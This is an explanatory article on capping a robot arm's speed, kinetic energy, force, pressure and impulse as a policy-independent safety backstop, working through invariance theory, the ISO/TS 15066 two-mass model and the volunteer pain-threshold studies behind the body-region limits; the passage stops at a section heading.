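# Physical limits on robot contact as a safety backstop for learned policies

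## What it means to limit a robot whatever its policy decides

Physical limits on robot contact are caps on quantities such as a robot's speed, kinetic energy or pushing force. Engineers set these caps so that a collision with a person does little or no harm. Factories use them where people work beside unfenced robot arms. They can also protect people from control software whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

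Suppose a household robot arm is putting away dishes under the control of a learned policy, a trained model that turns camera images, joint readings and often a spoken instruction into movements. Someone leans in to pick up a cup, and the policy swings the arm towards that person's face. Nobody can promise at this point that the arm will miss, but an engineer may still be able to promise that it moves no faster than a certain speed, carries no more than a certain energy and stops pushing above a certain force. This kind of protection is a backstop, which limits the harm after the policy and any check on its decisions have failed.

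### Why nobody can check every output

A conventional factory robot repeats a programmed path, so an engineer can watch the whole program run before anyone comes near. A learned policy computes each movement from what the cameras show. The number of possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, has about 24,000 digits. Real robots use larger colour images together with free-form language, so tests can cover only a sample of the possible inputs. Researchers have proved safety properties for some neural-network controllers, but Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) judge in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that such systems are often too complex for a rigorous guarantee.

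Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which take in images and an instruction and output motion. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) finds that these models have weak contact safety, partly because few recordings exist of robots failing or nearly failing while they touch something. The models also still misjudge how much force a task allows, and where. *VLPSA* (2026) points out that they issue actions in chunks, and more slowly than the robot's desired control rate. The arm therefore carries out part of each chunk based on an old image, and a person may have leaned in since it was taken.

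### Invariants, and what "independent of the policy" means

Control theory defines exactly what it means for a limit to hold under any command. A robot arm's state at any instant is the position and velocity of every joint. A command is admissible if the machine, as built and controlled, can carry it out. An invariant is a set of states that the robot, once inside, cannot leave under any admissible command. The definition is general enough that *Optimal Control of a SIR Epidemic With ICU Constraints and Target Objectives* (2021) uses it for the spread of disease, where the system must stay in the set at all later times from every starting point in the set and for every admissible control.

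The second "every" matters most here, because a weaker property, called viability or control invariance, requires only that some command keep the system inside. *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* draws the same contrast between one solution that stays in the set and all of them. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) also defines forward invariance, which holds for a system under one particular controller. Neither property is enough for the dish-stacking arm. Control invariance would show that a well-behaved policy could keep the arm within bounds, but not that this policy will. Showing forward invariance under the policy itself would require analysing the policy, which already looked hopeless.

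With ordinary motors, the set of states in which a robot arm moves no faster than some cap is not invariant, because a command for more torque at the cap takes the arm over it. A designer can make the set invariant by fitting motors and gears that cannot drive the arm any faster, or by adding a controller layer that removes any torque that would push the arm over the cap before it reaches the motors. Both measures restrict the admissible commands to those that keep the arm within the cap.

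The proof then needs to cover only the boundary of the set. Wang and colleagues give the control-invariant form of Nagumo's theorem, which requires that at each point on the boundary, at least one command keeps the state there or moves it back inside. For an invariant in the strong sense, every remaining command must do so. Checking this is feasible when checking the policy is not, because it involves joint speeds and the torques of a few motors but no camera images.

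Many conditions we would like to guarantee are not invariants. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall, which has not yet crashed but can no longer brake in time. They therefore distinguish the states that satisfy a rule now from the smaller set of states from which the system can keep satisfying it. "The arm never touches a face" has the same problem, made worse because the face moves too. A cap on the arm's own speed is easier to maintain because it involves only the arm.

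A guarantee is independent of the policy when its proof doesn't rely on how the policy picks its commands. Engineers can treat those commands as a disturbance, like wind on an aircraft. *Forward Invariance of Sets for Hybrid Dynamical Systems (Part II)* (2020) describes control designs that keep every trajectory in its starting set whatever values the disturbances take. Hobbs and colleagues similarly claim that the guarantee of what they call an assured run-time mechanism holds for any primary controller, the component that pursues the task. The proof gets no harder as that component grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it after an update, which is a considerable advantage when developers retrain policies often.

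In their opening example, a human takes the place of the learned policy. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Without having to determine why the pilot had stopped flying, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

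That system is a safety filter, which in a robot means software between the policy and the motors that passes safe commands and alters unsafe ones. Wang and colleagues divide such a filter into a monitor that checks each proposed command, a fallback controller that can keep the system safe, and a rule for overriding the command. *VLPSA* adds a filter of this type to a vision-language-action model, without retraining it, to keep the whole arm and anything it holds clear of moving obstacles. The filter works only if it has the obstacles' positions. A fixed cap on speed or energy doesn't need that information, so it still holds when the cameras have missed a person. Even with run-time protection, Hobbs and colleagues expect some confidence in the primary controller before it is deployed.

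### What the guarantee still rests on

Even when a proof of invariance holds whatever the policy decides, it applies only to a mathematical model of the machine. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds when the real machine differs significantly from that model.

The arm's modelled mass can differ from its real mass. The mass that matters in a collision is the reflected mass, which is the mass the robot presents at the point and in the direction of contact. It changes with posture, as Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) explain in their review of the safety limits in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, and the policy determines the posture. A cap on energy must therefore either assume the worst posture the policy could produce or come from a controller that recalculates the mass as the arm moves. Such a controller needs an accurate mass model of every link.

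The object in the gripper also affects how dangerous contact is. A cast-iron pan adds mass that the model may leave out. A kitchen knife adds little mass but concentrates the force on an edge. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) limits its contact analysis to blunt impact and sustained pressing because contact through sharp objects or tools needs further criteria.

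Caps that a controller enforces also depend on hardware. If a joint sensor reads low, the controller holds the arm to the wrong speed. If the brakes or motors are too weak for the load, the arm keeps moving after the controller commands a stop. Pagliarani and colleagues list observability, real-time computation and actuator strength among the conditions for such guarantees, and industrial standards accordingly set minimum reliability levels for safety functions. A limit that comes from a small motor or a light arm depends on fewer of these conditions, but it still relies on the mass model and the tool.

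Finally, the harm depends on the person. The same blow does more damage to an eye than to a forearm, and someone who can recoil fares better than someone with their back to a cupboard. Pagliarani and colleagues mention contact near a premature infant's head as a case that needs separate evidence. Zanella and colleagues ask how a robot could stay "safe" if someone runs into it while it stands still. Capping the robot's speed doesn't help in that case, because only the person is moving.

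### Injury as energy

The reason for capping energy and force predates collaborative robotics and comes from public health. Accident researchers had long looked for failings in the people who caused accidents. In 1942, Hugh De Haven published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet, which instead examined what the impact had done to their bodies. In 1949, the epidemiologist John Gordon compared injuries to infectious diseases, with an object such as a loose board or a glass door in place of the germ.

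In 1961 the experimental psychologist James Gibson wrote that injuries "can be produced only by some energy interchange", and he sorted the sources of injury into mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical and electrical energy. The physician William Haddon quotes the passage in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*, a 1980 retrospective, and says he reached essentially the same view independently three months later. *Injuries are not accidents* (Bonilla-Escobar and Gutiérrez, 2014) also credits Gibson with the first clear statement of the idea. Haddon developed it into a method that treats energy as the agent of injury and a moving object as its carrier, just as a parasite is the agent of malaria and a mosquito carries it.

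Whether energy injures a person depends on how much is transferred and how fast. Haddon observed that astronauts absorb enormous mechanical energy during a launch without harm because the transfer is slow enough to keep the forces below the body's injury thresholds. In Runyan and Baker's (2009) summary of his position, *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, damage occurs when energy arrives in quantities or at rates that the body cannot withstand. The World Health Organization has since adopted the idea, defining injury as bodily damage from acute exposure to energy beyond physiological tolerance (definition reproduced in *Towards High-Accuracy Athletic Injury Predictions Using a First-Principles Modelling Approach*).

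Several of Haddon's ten general strategies against harm have counterparts in a robot. One is to reduce the amount of the hazard. His example was lower vehicle speeds, and the robot counterpart is a cap on the arm's speed. Brakes correspond to changing the hazard's rate of release, and a lighter or more yielding arm corresponds to changing its basic qualities, as a breakaway roadside pole does. Haddon also noted that machine guards and electrical insulation prevent injuries whether or not anyone understands why people touch the machine or the wire. The same reasoning supports a physical backstop for a learned policy, because the backstop can limit harm even when no one understands why the policy acted as it did.

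The energy view does not cover every harm. Haddon had to add agents such as water and carbon monoxide, which injure by interfering with the body's own energy exchange. A robot can also harm someone by handing them the wrong medicine, which transfers hardly any energy. This is a behavioural hazard, meaning harm that comes from what the robot does or omits.

### Free and clamped contact

How much a struck body part has to absorb depends on whether it can move away. In free contact it can, as when the arm hits the shoulder of someone standing in the middle of the kitchen. In clamped contact, something behind the body part holds it in place. The usual example is a hand between the gripper and the worktop, but a head against a wall is more dangerous.

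How long contact lasts also matters. Zanella and colleagues describe a typical collision as a brief first impact, the transient phase, followed by a quasi-static phase of slower, sustained pressing. The standards set the boundary at half a second. In the transient phase, the load comes mostly from the arm's existing motion. In the quasi-static phase, the motors can keep pushing for as long as the policy commands it, so an arm that arrived gently can still crush a finger. A speed cap alone therefore does not cover clamped contact, which also needs a force cap.

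The standards use the same terms for a person's freedom to move and for how the load changes over time. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the current industrial standard defines transient contact as an impact from which the body part can recoil, and quasi-static contact as clamping or crushing from which it cannot. Yet when a fast gripper strikes a hand on a worktop, the clamped contact also includes a transient phase. It is clearer to use one pair of terms for freedom to move and another for the load over time.

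### From ISO/TS 15066 to Annex M

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, listed four ways for people and robots to share a space but gave no technical detail. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 added that detail in 2016. Only one of the four methods, power and force limiting, allows contact with a moving robot. For this method, the specification introduced body-region limits, which set a maximum force and pressure for each of 29 places on the body. These limits were derived largely from the loads at which volunteers first reported pain, with separate values for transient and quasi-static contact.

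When the International Organization for Standardization revised ISO 10218-2 in 2025, it moved these limits into Annex M. Zanella and colleagues and Hartmann and colleagues agree that the values did not change. The annex is "informative", which in a standard means guidance rather than a requirement, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the binding main text refers to it, and they consider it essential for setting up a robot's safety functions. The revision also dropped the term "collaborative robot". Only an application can now count as collaborative, and an application includes the workpiece and the task program as well as the arm, so the assessment covers the pan and the knife.

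Neither part of ISO 10218 covers a household arm. ISO 10218-2:2025 excludes domestic settings, and ISO 10218-1:2025, the part for robot manufacturers, excludes consumer products and service robots that deal with the public. A company that builds a dish-stacking robot can still adopt the values in Annex M, but neither part requires it to. The pain measurements behind those values came from healthy adult volunteers.

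## How a robot's motion becomes energy, impulse, force and pressure on the body

Annex M gives its limits as loads on the body, such as 280 N on a hand. An engineer can't simply enter that number into a robot, because the force in a collision depends on the person's hand as well as the robot's arm. The engineer can set the robot's speed, though, and the standards include a short calculation that converts a force limit into a speed limit. The result depends heavily on the masses and stiffness used in the calculation.

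### The two-mass model

The model treats a collision as one-dimensional, along the direction of contact. The robot is a single mass m_R, its reflected mass. The struck body part is a second mass m_H, and the soft tissue between them is a spring of stiffness k. The body part starts at rest and the robot arrives at speed v. Only the spring exerts force on the two masses.

As the spring compresses, it slows the robot and pushes the body part along. Compression is greatest when both are moving at the same speed, v*. Momentum before and at that instant must be equal:

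m_R·v = (m_R + m_H)·v*, so v* = v·m_R/(m_R + m_H)

The kinetic energy was ½·m_R·v² before contact and is now ½·(m_R + m_H)·v*². The spring holds the difference, which is the transferred energy:

E = ½·[m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H)]·v² = ½·μ·v²

The expression in square brackets is the reduced mass, μ. It is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. A linear spring that pushes back with force F stores energy F²/(2k), so setting the two energies equal gives the peak force, and rearranging gives the highest speed that keeps it below a limit F_max:

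F = v·√(kμ), and v_max = F_max/√(kμ)

Force therefore rises in proportion to speed, but only with the square root of reduced mass and stiffness. Halving the speed halves the force, while halving the reduced mass cuts it by 29%.

ISO/TS 15066 reaches the same limit by assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the bodies don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks before any rebound begins. The linear spring is a bigger simplification. *Modeling Human–Robot Impact Dynamics in Collaborative Applications* (2026) compares contact models in which force typically grows with the 1.5th power of the indentation. Some of these models also include a damping term.

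The mass assigned to a body part can be greater than the mass of the part alone. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but Zanella and colleagues report that the standard assigns it 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. The standard assigns a thigh the whole body's mass of 75 kg, on the grounds that a standing person can't pull a leg away.

### Reflected mass

The robot's mass in the formula is its reflected mass, the effective mass at the point and in the direction of contact, rather than its total mass. A uniform 6 kg link that turns about a pivot at one end behaves like a 2 kg mass when its tip strikes someone sideways. Halfway along, it behaves like 8 kg, for the same reason that a door is harder to push near its hinges. If the contact force points straight along the link towards the pivot, the joint can't turn in response, and the reflected mass is infinite.

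For an arm with several joints, engineers use a formula that Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, trace to the roboticist Oussama Khatib:

m_R = 1/(uᵀ·J·M⁻¹·Jᵀ·u)

Here u is a vector of length one in the direction of contact. The matrix M describes how hard the joints are to accelerate, and the matrix J (the Jacobian) converts joint speeds into the velocity of the contact point. Reading from the right, Jᵀ turns a push of one newton along u into joint torques, M⁻¹ turns those torques into joint accelerations, and J turns those accelerations into acceleration of the contact point. The denominator is the acceleration that one newton produces, so its reciprocal is a mass. *AthenaZero* (2026), which describes a low-inertia two-armed robot, splits M into the inertia of the links, which changes with posture, and the inertia of the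 motors, which doesn't. A model that leaves out the motors' inertia gives too low a mass.

ISO/TS 15066 offers a shortcut that needs neither matrix:

m_R = M_total/2 + m_L

where M_total is the mass of all the moving parts and m_L is the payload, including the tool. For the single link above, this gives 3 kg, which is too high at the tip and far too low halfway along.

On real arms, the shortcut usually overestimates the mass and so sets the speed limit too low. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) describes the overestimates as often large. For one Franka Emika arm, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, list 5.54 kg from the shortcut and 2.9 kg from the full formula. Zanella and colleagues calculated the reflected mass of the same type of arm across its workspace, in 20 directions at each position. Using the shortcut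 instead lowered the average speed limit to 70% of its value for the face, 56% for the thigh and 90% for the hand. The hand's limit fell least because the hand's own small mass largely determines μ. These figures are averages, and in any posture where the reflected mass exceeds the shortcut's estimate, the shortcut permits too high a speed. A learned policy may move the arm into such a posture.

Svarny and colleagues measured how impact force varies with position by driving two collaborative arms, a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa, down onto a force gauge 934 times. The force varied by more than 100% across the workspace and was highest low down and close to the base. The standard's formula, which does not account for position, gave forces that were too low in some places and too high in others. Reflected mass calculated for a simple three-link arm followed the same trend as the measurements. Svarny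 and colleagues leave open whether mass explains the whole pattern, because the robots' controllers also reacted to the impacts.

### A hand and a 4 kg arm

Suppose the dish-stacking arm has a reflected mass of 4 kg when it meets someone's hand. This is realistic, as *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) reports a calculated 4.26 kg for the arm in its collision tests. The standard gives a hand a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm, and limits the force on it to 280 N in transient contact and 140 N in quasi-static contact. A clamped hand can't move, so m_H is treated as infinite and μ equals the robot's 4 kg.

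| Contact and force limit | Reduced mass | Highest speed | Arm's kinetic energy | Energy into the hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, 280 N | 0.52 kg | 1.4 m/s | 4.0 J | 0.52 J |
| Clamped, 280 N | 4 kg | 0.51 m/s | 0.52 J | 0.52 J |
| Clamped, 140 N | 4 kg | 0.26 m/s | 0.13 J | 0.13 J |

A free hand takes up only 13% of the arm's energy because it moves off with the arm after a few milliseconds, whereas a clamped hand takes up all of it. If the arm is moving at the free-contact limit of 1.4 m/s and the hand is against the worktop, the model predicts a peak force of about 775 N, nearly three times the transient limit. The peak force on a free hand is √[m_H/(m_R + m_H)] times the force on a clamped one, or 0.36 times here. *Modeling Human–Robot Impact Dynamics in Collaborative Applications* explains that, under the test specification ISO/PAS 5672, test engineers can strike a rigidly mounted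 device and use this ratio to scale down the measured force, which gives an estimate of what a free body part would receive.

The 0.51 m/s figure comes from applying the transient limit to the first force peak. It is valid only if the arm then stops or backs off, so that the force is no more than 140 N after half a second. The lower speed keeps even the first peak below the quasi-static limit.

A careless reading of the standard gives a third answer for the clamped hand, 0.71 m/s, which comes from putting 140 N and a 0.6 kg hand into the formula. According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066 accounts for clamping by lowering the force limit, without changing the masses in the model. But at 0.71 m/s, the model gives a force of 388 N on a hand that can't move, well above both limits. Zanella and colleagues find the largest gaps between the two calculations for the hands, arms and neck,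 and recommend using the infinite mass whenever clamping is possible.

As m_R grows, μ approaches the hand's 0.6 kg, so the free-hand speed limit levels off at about 1.3 m/s. On this calculation, a machine with a reflected mass of 400 kg could strike a free hand almost as fast as the 4 kg arm, while carrying nearly 350 J of kinetic energy. The formula covers only the first compression of the tissue, and Zanella and colleagues warn that the remaining energy can cause further motion after the impact.

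### Motors that keep pushing

Momentum is conserved only if nothing outside pushes on the two masses. A real arm has motors, and they may keep driving it forward after contact. Suppose they push with a constant force F_m while a clamped hand compresses by a distance x. The motors then do work F_m·x on top of the energy the arm brought with it:

½·m_R·v² + F_m·x = ½·k·x²

Solving for the peak force, k·x, gives

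F = F_m + √(F_m² + k·m_R·v²)

For the 4 kg arm moving at 0.51 m/s, a steady motor push of 100 N raises the peak contact force from 280 N to almost 400 N. By the time the force peaks, the motors have added 0.53 J, slightly more than the arm's kinetic energy before contact. Without damping, even an arm that starts at rest against the hand briefly presses with 200 N, twice the motor force.

Many controllers don't hold the motor force constant. *Modeling the Contact Force in Constrained Human–Robot Collisions* (Herbster, Behrens and Elkmann, 2023) describes two stages. At first the contact slows the arm, and the motion controller raises the motor force to keep the commanded speed. The robot begins an emergency stop only when a force or torque reading passes a threshold. The peak force then depends on how far the arm travels before and during braking. At 0.51 m/s against a stiffness of 75 N/mm,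 the contact force climbs by about 38 N every millisecond and reaches 280 N after 3.7 mm. The robot has to detect the contact and brake within that distance. In the paper's experiments, the model agreed with some collaborative robots but not with others. *An extended two-mass model for clamping hazards in human-robot-collaboration* (Byner, Clever and colleagues, 2022) also makes the permitted speed depend on how sensitively the robot detects a collision.

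Robots seem to differ in whether they can react in time to lower the first force peak. In the two-mass model with no motor push, that peak comes about 11 milliseconds after contact for the clamped hand and 4 milliseconds for the free one. Thumm and colleagues' robot reacted within 100 milliseconds, which limits sustained pressing but is too late to lower the peak, and they consider such reaction schemes generally too slow to do so. Svarny and colleagues think the controllers in their two arms probably did influence the first phase. Lowering the KUKA's torque threshold from 30 to 10 N·m reduced the forces by about 5%, and the UR10e actively bounced back, so it never clamped the gauge.

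Kirschner and colleagues tested the formula by running four commercial arms at speeds where the formula, with the standard's shortcut for the robot's mass, predicted 280 N on a clamped hand. The measured peaks ranged from 228 N to 427 N. They then used a more accurate, lower reflected mass for the Franka arm, which allowed a higher speed, and the force rose to 347 N at one position and 413 N at another. The shortcut's overestimate of the mass had probably offset some of the motor energy that the model omits, so correcting only the mass made the result less safe. For contact with the back, the formula mostly predicted more force than the gauge recorded.

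Both groups conclude that engineers need to measure impacts. Svarny and colleagues fitted an equation to impacts at 27 combinations of position and speed, and for the UR10e it never underestimated a measured force by more than 4%. They don't expect the fit to apply to another robot, or even to another impact direction on the same robot. Kirschner and colleagues estimate that checking three contact points for two body parts takes about five hours. That may be tolerable for a fixed program, but a learned policy can bring any part of the arm into contact from any direction, so nobody can list the contact points beforehand. The alternative is to set limits that hold for every possible contact.

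### What the robot alone can bound

**Speed** depends only on the positions and velocities of the robot's joints, so a cap on it can be an invariant of the kind described earlier. The cap has to cover the whole arm. The UR10e in Svarny and colleagues' tests had separate limits for the tool and the elbow, both set at 0.75 m/s. However, a speed cap doesn't account for mass. The final draft of ISO 10218-2 includes a reduced-speed mode that treats contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. Thumm and colleagues criticise this mode because heavy robots can exceed the force limits at that speed. In the two-mass model, a 4 kg arm moving at 0.25 m/s exerts 137 N on a clamped hand, while a 15 kg arm at the same speed exerts 265 N.

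**Kinetic energy** takes the mass into account. When a given contact point moves at speed v in a given direction, the least total kinetic energy the arm can have is ½·m_R·v². If the mass model is correct, a cap on the total therefore limits this energy at every point on the arm and in every direction of contact, which is useful when the policy is unpredictable.

A total energy cap of 0.52 J limits the 4 kg arm to 0.51 m/s even when the hand is free and 1.4 m/s would be acceptable. Zanella and colleagues point out that researchers often impose this stricter condition without saying that it assumes clamping. The cap also doesn't account for the person's kinetic energy. Thumm and colleagues use 1.6 m/s as the maximum speed at which a body part approaches a robot. If a free hand moving at that speed meets the arm coming the other way at 0.5 m/s, the model gives a force of about 415 N. The safety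 guarantee from Thumm and colleagues assumes that people don't actively move into a harmful contact.

**Force** during the first impact depends on the tissue as well as the robot. If a hand absorbs 0.52 J, the peak force is 280 N. The same energy produces about 190 N in the back, which is less stiff (35 N/mm). An engineer who doesn't know which body part the robot will hit can therefore limit impact force only by assuming the stiffest part it might hit. In sustained pressing, stiffness no longer matters and the motors determine the force, so a torque limit can bound it. But the force that a given torque produces depends on the robot's posture. When its arm is almost straight, modest joint torques can produce a very large force along the arm's length. Kirschner and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 says to avoid contact in such postures altogether.

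**Pressure** is force divided by contact area, which depends on the shape of the robot, the tool and the body part. A force of 140 N produces 140 N/cm² over one square centimetre and ten times that on an edge with a tenth of the area. Zanella and colleagues note that, where pressure sets the limit, doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed. A designer can guarantee a minimum area for a rounded arm housing but not for whatever the policy has the robot pick up. For contact with a clamped hand, Thumm and colleagues allow 0.49 J from a blunt surface, the standard's energy limit for the hand, but only 0.02 J from an edge. For a 4 kg arm, these limits correspond to speeds of about 0.5 m/s and 0.1 m/s.

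**Power** is the rate at which energy flows, or force multiplied by speed. A robot can limit the power of its own motors, and Svarny and colleagues' UR10e had a setting of 200 W. This restricts how quickly the arm can gain energy, both before contact and while it presses, but not how quickly a moving arm transfers the energy it already has. Even with its motors switched off, the 4 kg arm moving at 1.4 m/s puts 0.52 J into a free hand in about 4 milliseconds, an average of about 126 W. Zanella and colleagues report that researchers have begun to cap power as well as energy, because a robot that stays within its energy limit can still release that energy suddenly during contact.

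**Impulse** is force added up over the time of contact, and it equals the change in momentum. A body with mass m and kinetic energy E has momentum √(2mE), so under the same energy limit a heavier machine can deliver a larger impulse. At 1 J, a 2 kg arm moves at 1 m/s and has 2 N·s of momentum, while a 50 kg machine moves at 0.2 m/s and has 10 N·s.

How much of this momentum reaches the person also depends on the person's mass. If each machine hits a 75 kg person who is free to move, and we treat the person as a single mass, the light arm delivers 1.9 N·s by the time machine and person are moving together, and the heavy machine delivers 6 N·s. The heavy machine's peak force is about a fifth lower, so it would seem gentler if we compared only force. But it delivers about three times the impulse, which matters if the danger is a fall.

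A robot's motors can add far more impulse during contact than its moving arm delivers on impact. A steady push of 140 N for half a second delivers 70 N·s, about twelve times the momentum of a 4 kg arm moving at 1.4 m/s. Bounding the impulse therefore requires a cap on the robot's momentum before contact and limits on how hard and how long it pushes afterwards.

ISO 10218-2 doesn't set impulse limits by body region. Thumm and colleagues list limits on force, pressure and energy in its final draft, but none on impulse. Researchers who want to compare impulses have to add the measure themselves. The *IROS2022 collision experiment data*, which cover different robot reactions to contact, include peak and sustained force, as used in ISO/TS 15066 and earlier work, and also the change in momentum. Some robots let the user cap momentum. In Svarny and colleagues' tests, the UR10e's limit was set to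 10 kg·m/s, which is the same as 10 N·s, but this single value applies to the whole machine regardless of which part of the body it might hit.

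## Where the pain limits for each body region come from

Researchers have tested some of the body-region limits used in the speed calculations so far better than others. The pressure limits come from measurements on volunteers in Mainz, and the force limits come from older literature. The transient limits are the quasi-static limits doubled. Later experiments in Germany and South Korea suggest that in many body regions pain begins well below the limit.

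### The Mainz pressure measurements

The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), which insures employees against accidents at work, paid for the study behind the pressure limits. Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014) explain in *Kollaborierende Roboter* that an earlier review had found no systematic, standardised measurements of pressure pain across the human body. They tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 worked in metal processing.

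The team used an algometer, a machine that presses a probe against the body with rising force. The probe was square with rounded edges, and its face measured about 1.9 cm². The force rose by 5 N per second at most of the 29 sites, but by 2 N per second at the temple, the neck muscle and the chewing muscle in the jaw. Supports held the body part still. The volunteer pressed a button as soon as the pressure became painful, and the probe withdrew. The force at that moment is the volunteer's pain-onset threshold. The team measured it three times at each site and averaged the results.

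Pain thresholds differed widely between parts of the body and between people. Half the volunteers felt pain in the chewing muscle at 15 N or less, while the median threshold for the pad of the forefinger was about 60 N. On the forehead, the most sensitive person reported pain at 10 N and the least sensitive at 114 N.

The team covered the probe with a thin film of sensors to find the peak pressure under it. The film could not reach the corners, where the pressure tended to be highest, so the team extrapolated the missing values and rescaled the result to match the total force. This calculation strongly affects the limits. Spread evenly over the probe, 15 N would produce a pressure of about 8 N/cm², but the median peak pressure reported for the chewing muscle is 66 N/cm². According to DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015), the standards use specific pressure values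 selected from the measured distribution.

### Force limits from the literature

The force limits have a weaker basis. *From Head to Toe* (Behrens and Elkmann, 2019) distinguishes values in ISO/TS 15066 that volunteer studies had verified from values taken from the literature without verification. Behrens and Elkmann had searched more than 800 sources for data on impacts and found only a few usable studies.

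One likely source of the standard's limits is a set of recommendations that German accident insurers published in 2011. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (Han and colleagues, 2024), which reports a Korean impact trial, lists them among the sources. Muttray and colleagues describe the recommended limits as provisional values from a literature search, meant to prevent bleeding wounds, fractures and other lasting damage to the skeleton. That is a looser criterion than the onset of pain.

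In the Mainz data, even the least sensitive volunteer felt pain at a force below the ISO limit at 24 of the 29 sites. On the back of the non-dominant hand, for example, the highest pain threshold was 119 N and the limit is 140 N. But the Mainz probe was small and hard, whereas the force limits are meant for blunt contact over a larger area. For a small probe, the pressure limit should apply first.

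Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, explain how the two limits are meant to work together. For a small contact area, the permitted force is the pressure limit multiplied by the area. It rises with the area until it reaches the force limit, and then stays constant. Nobody knows in advance at what area this happens, so a robot has to meet both limits. They relate this to the way the spinal cord adds up pain signals. A few strong signals from a small area can cross the threshold for pain, and so can many weak ones from a large area.

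One experiment does not fit this simple account. Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, pressed square probes of three sizes on the arms and hands of 11 men. At all six sites, it took the most force to cause pain with the middle probe, which was 14 mm wide like the one in Mainz. Near the elbow, it took an average of 64 N, compared with 20 N for a 7 mm probe and 32 N for a 24 mm one. The group was small and the cause of this pattern is unknown, but the result raises doubts about using one force limit for every large contact area.

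*Evaluation of force pain thresholds* reports that ISO/TS 15066 obtains its transient limits by doubling the quasi-static values. It cites 1997 work by Yamada and colleagues and the newer German tests for the underlying observation that people tolerate about twice as much force in an impact as in slow pressing. Behrens and Elkmann note that ISO/TS 15066 does not allow impacts to the head or neck.

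### The Fraunhofer tests

Between 2015 and 2019, the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation in Magdeburg tested 112 volunteers to replace the provisional limits. It worked with doctors from the city's university and collected about 29,000 results, covering 28 of the 29 sites. Behrens and Pliske explain that the doctors ruled out the neck muscle because nerves that control vital functions run close to it. A load there might have made a volunteer lose consciousness and fall.

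The team tested slow pressing, which they call pinching, with the same type of algometer as in Mainz, but an operator turned it by hand. For impacts, they built a pendulum that could strike at up to 1.25 m/s. It weighed about 16 kg in one session and about 6 kg in another, which is roughly the range of reflected mass of a collaborative robot. The operator increased the speed a little after every blow, usually by 0.05 m/s, until the volunteer said that one had hurt. The true threshold lay between the last two blows, so the team used the midpoint. Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds through headphones so they wouldn't tense their muscles before the impact.

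The pressure limits come from tests with a square aluminium probe like the one in Mainz. For the force limits, the team used a foam disc 30 mm across, which spread the load evenly. The table compares the team's proposed limits with the ISO values listed in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022). In the ISO column, the impact values are twice the pinching values.

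| Site | Pinching force, ISO (N) | Pinching force, Fraunhofer (N) | Impact force, ISO (N) | Impact force, Fraunhofer (N) | Pinching pressure, ISO (N/cm²) | Pinching pressure, Fraunhofer (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 110 | not allowed | 150 | 130 | 110 |
| Shoulder joint | 210 | 60 | 420 | 100 | 160 | 60 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 60 | 220 | 90 | 140 | 50 |
| Back of hand | 140 | 150 | 280 | 250 | 190 | 170 |
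| Thigh | 220 | 140 | 440 | 200 | 250 | 70 |
| Shin | 130 | 150 | 260 | 260 | 220 | 130 |

The two sets of force limits are close for the hand and shin, but the proposed impact limit for the shoulder is less than a quarter of the ISO value. In the two-mass model, a robot that might hit someone's shoulder would therefore have to move at less than a quarter of the speed ISO allows. If the dish-stacking arm could only hit the back of a free hand, it would have to slow from 1.4 m/s to about 1.25 m/s.

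The pressure limits differ most where the tissue is soft. The Fraunhofer team checked the difference by repeating the Mainz procedure with a control group of 11 people. The Mainz 90th percentiles were almost three times as high on average. For the abdomen, they were 335 N/cm² in Mainz and 49 N/cm² in the control group. The team argued that soft tissue spreads a load, so a peak of 335 N/cm² should correspond to a force of roughly 335 N. But 90% of the Mainz volunteers felt pain in the abdomen at 47 N or less. That suggests the Mainz calculation overestimated the peaks, although the Fraunhofer team also had to estimate the pressure at the corners of its probe and lacked the money to validate its method.

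Korean data support the lower values. In *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (2019), Park, Han and colleagues tested 90 men at 15 sites with a probe of the same size. The 90th-percentile pain thresholds were on average only about 20% above the Fraunhofer values for men, though the differences were much larger at some sites. In the 2022 study, Han and colleagues tested 40 men in their twenties at all 29 sites. Three quarters felt pain at or below 71 N/cm² in the thigh and 39 N/cm² in the abdomen. Both values are much closer to the Fraunhofer limits than to ISO's.

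ISO has not adopted the newer values, since its 2025 revision left the limits unchanged.

### What the 75th percentile means

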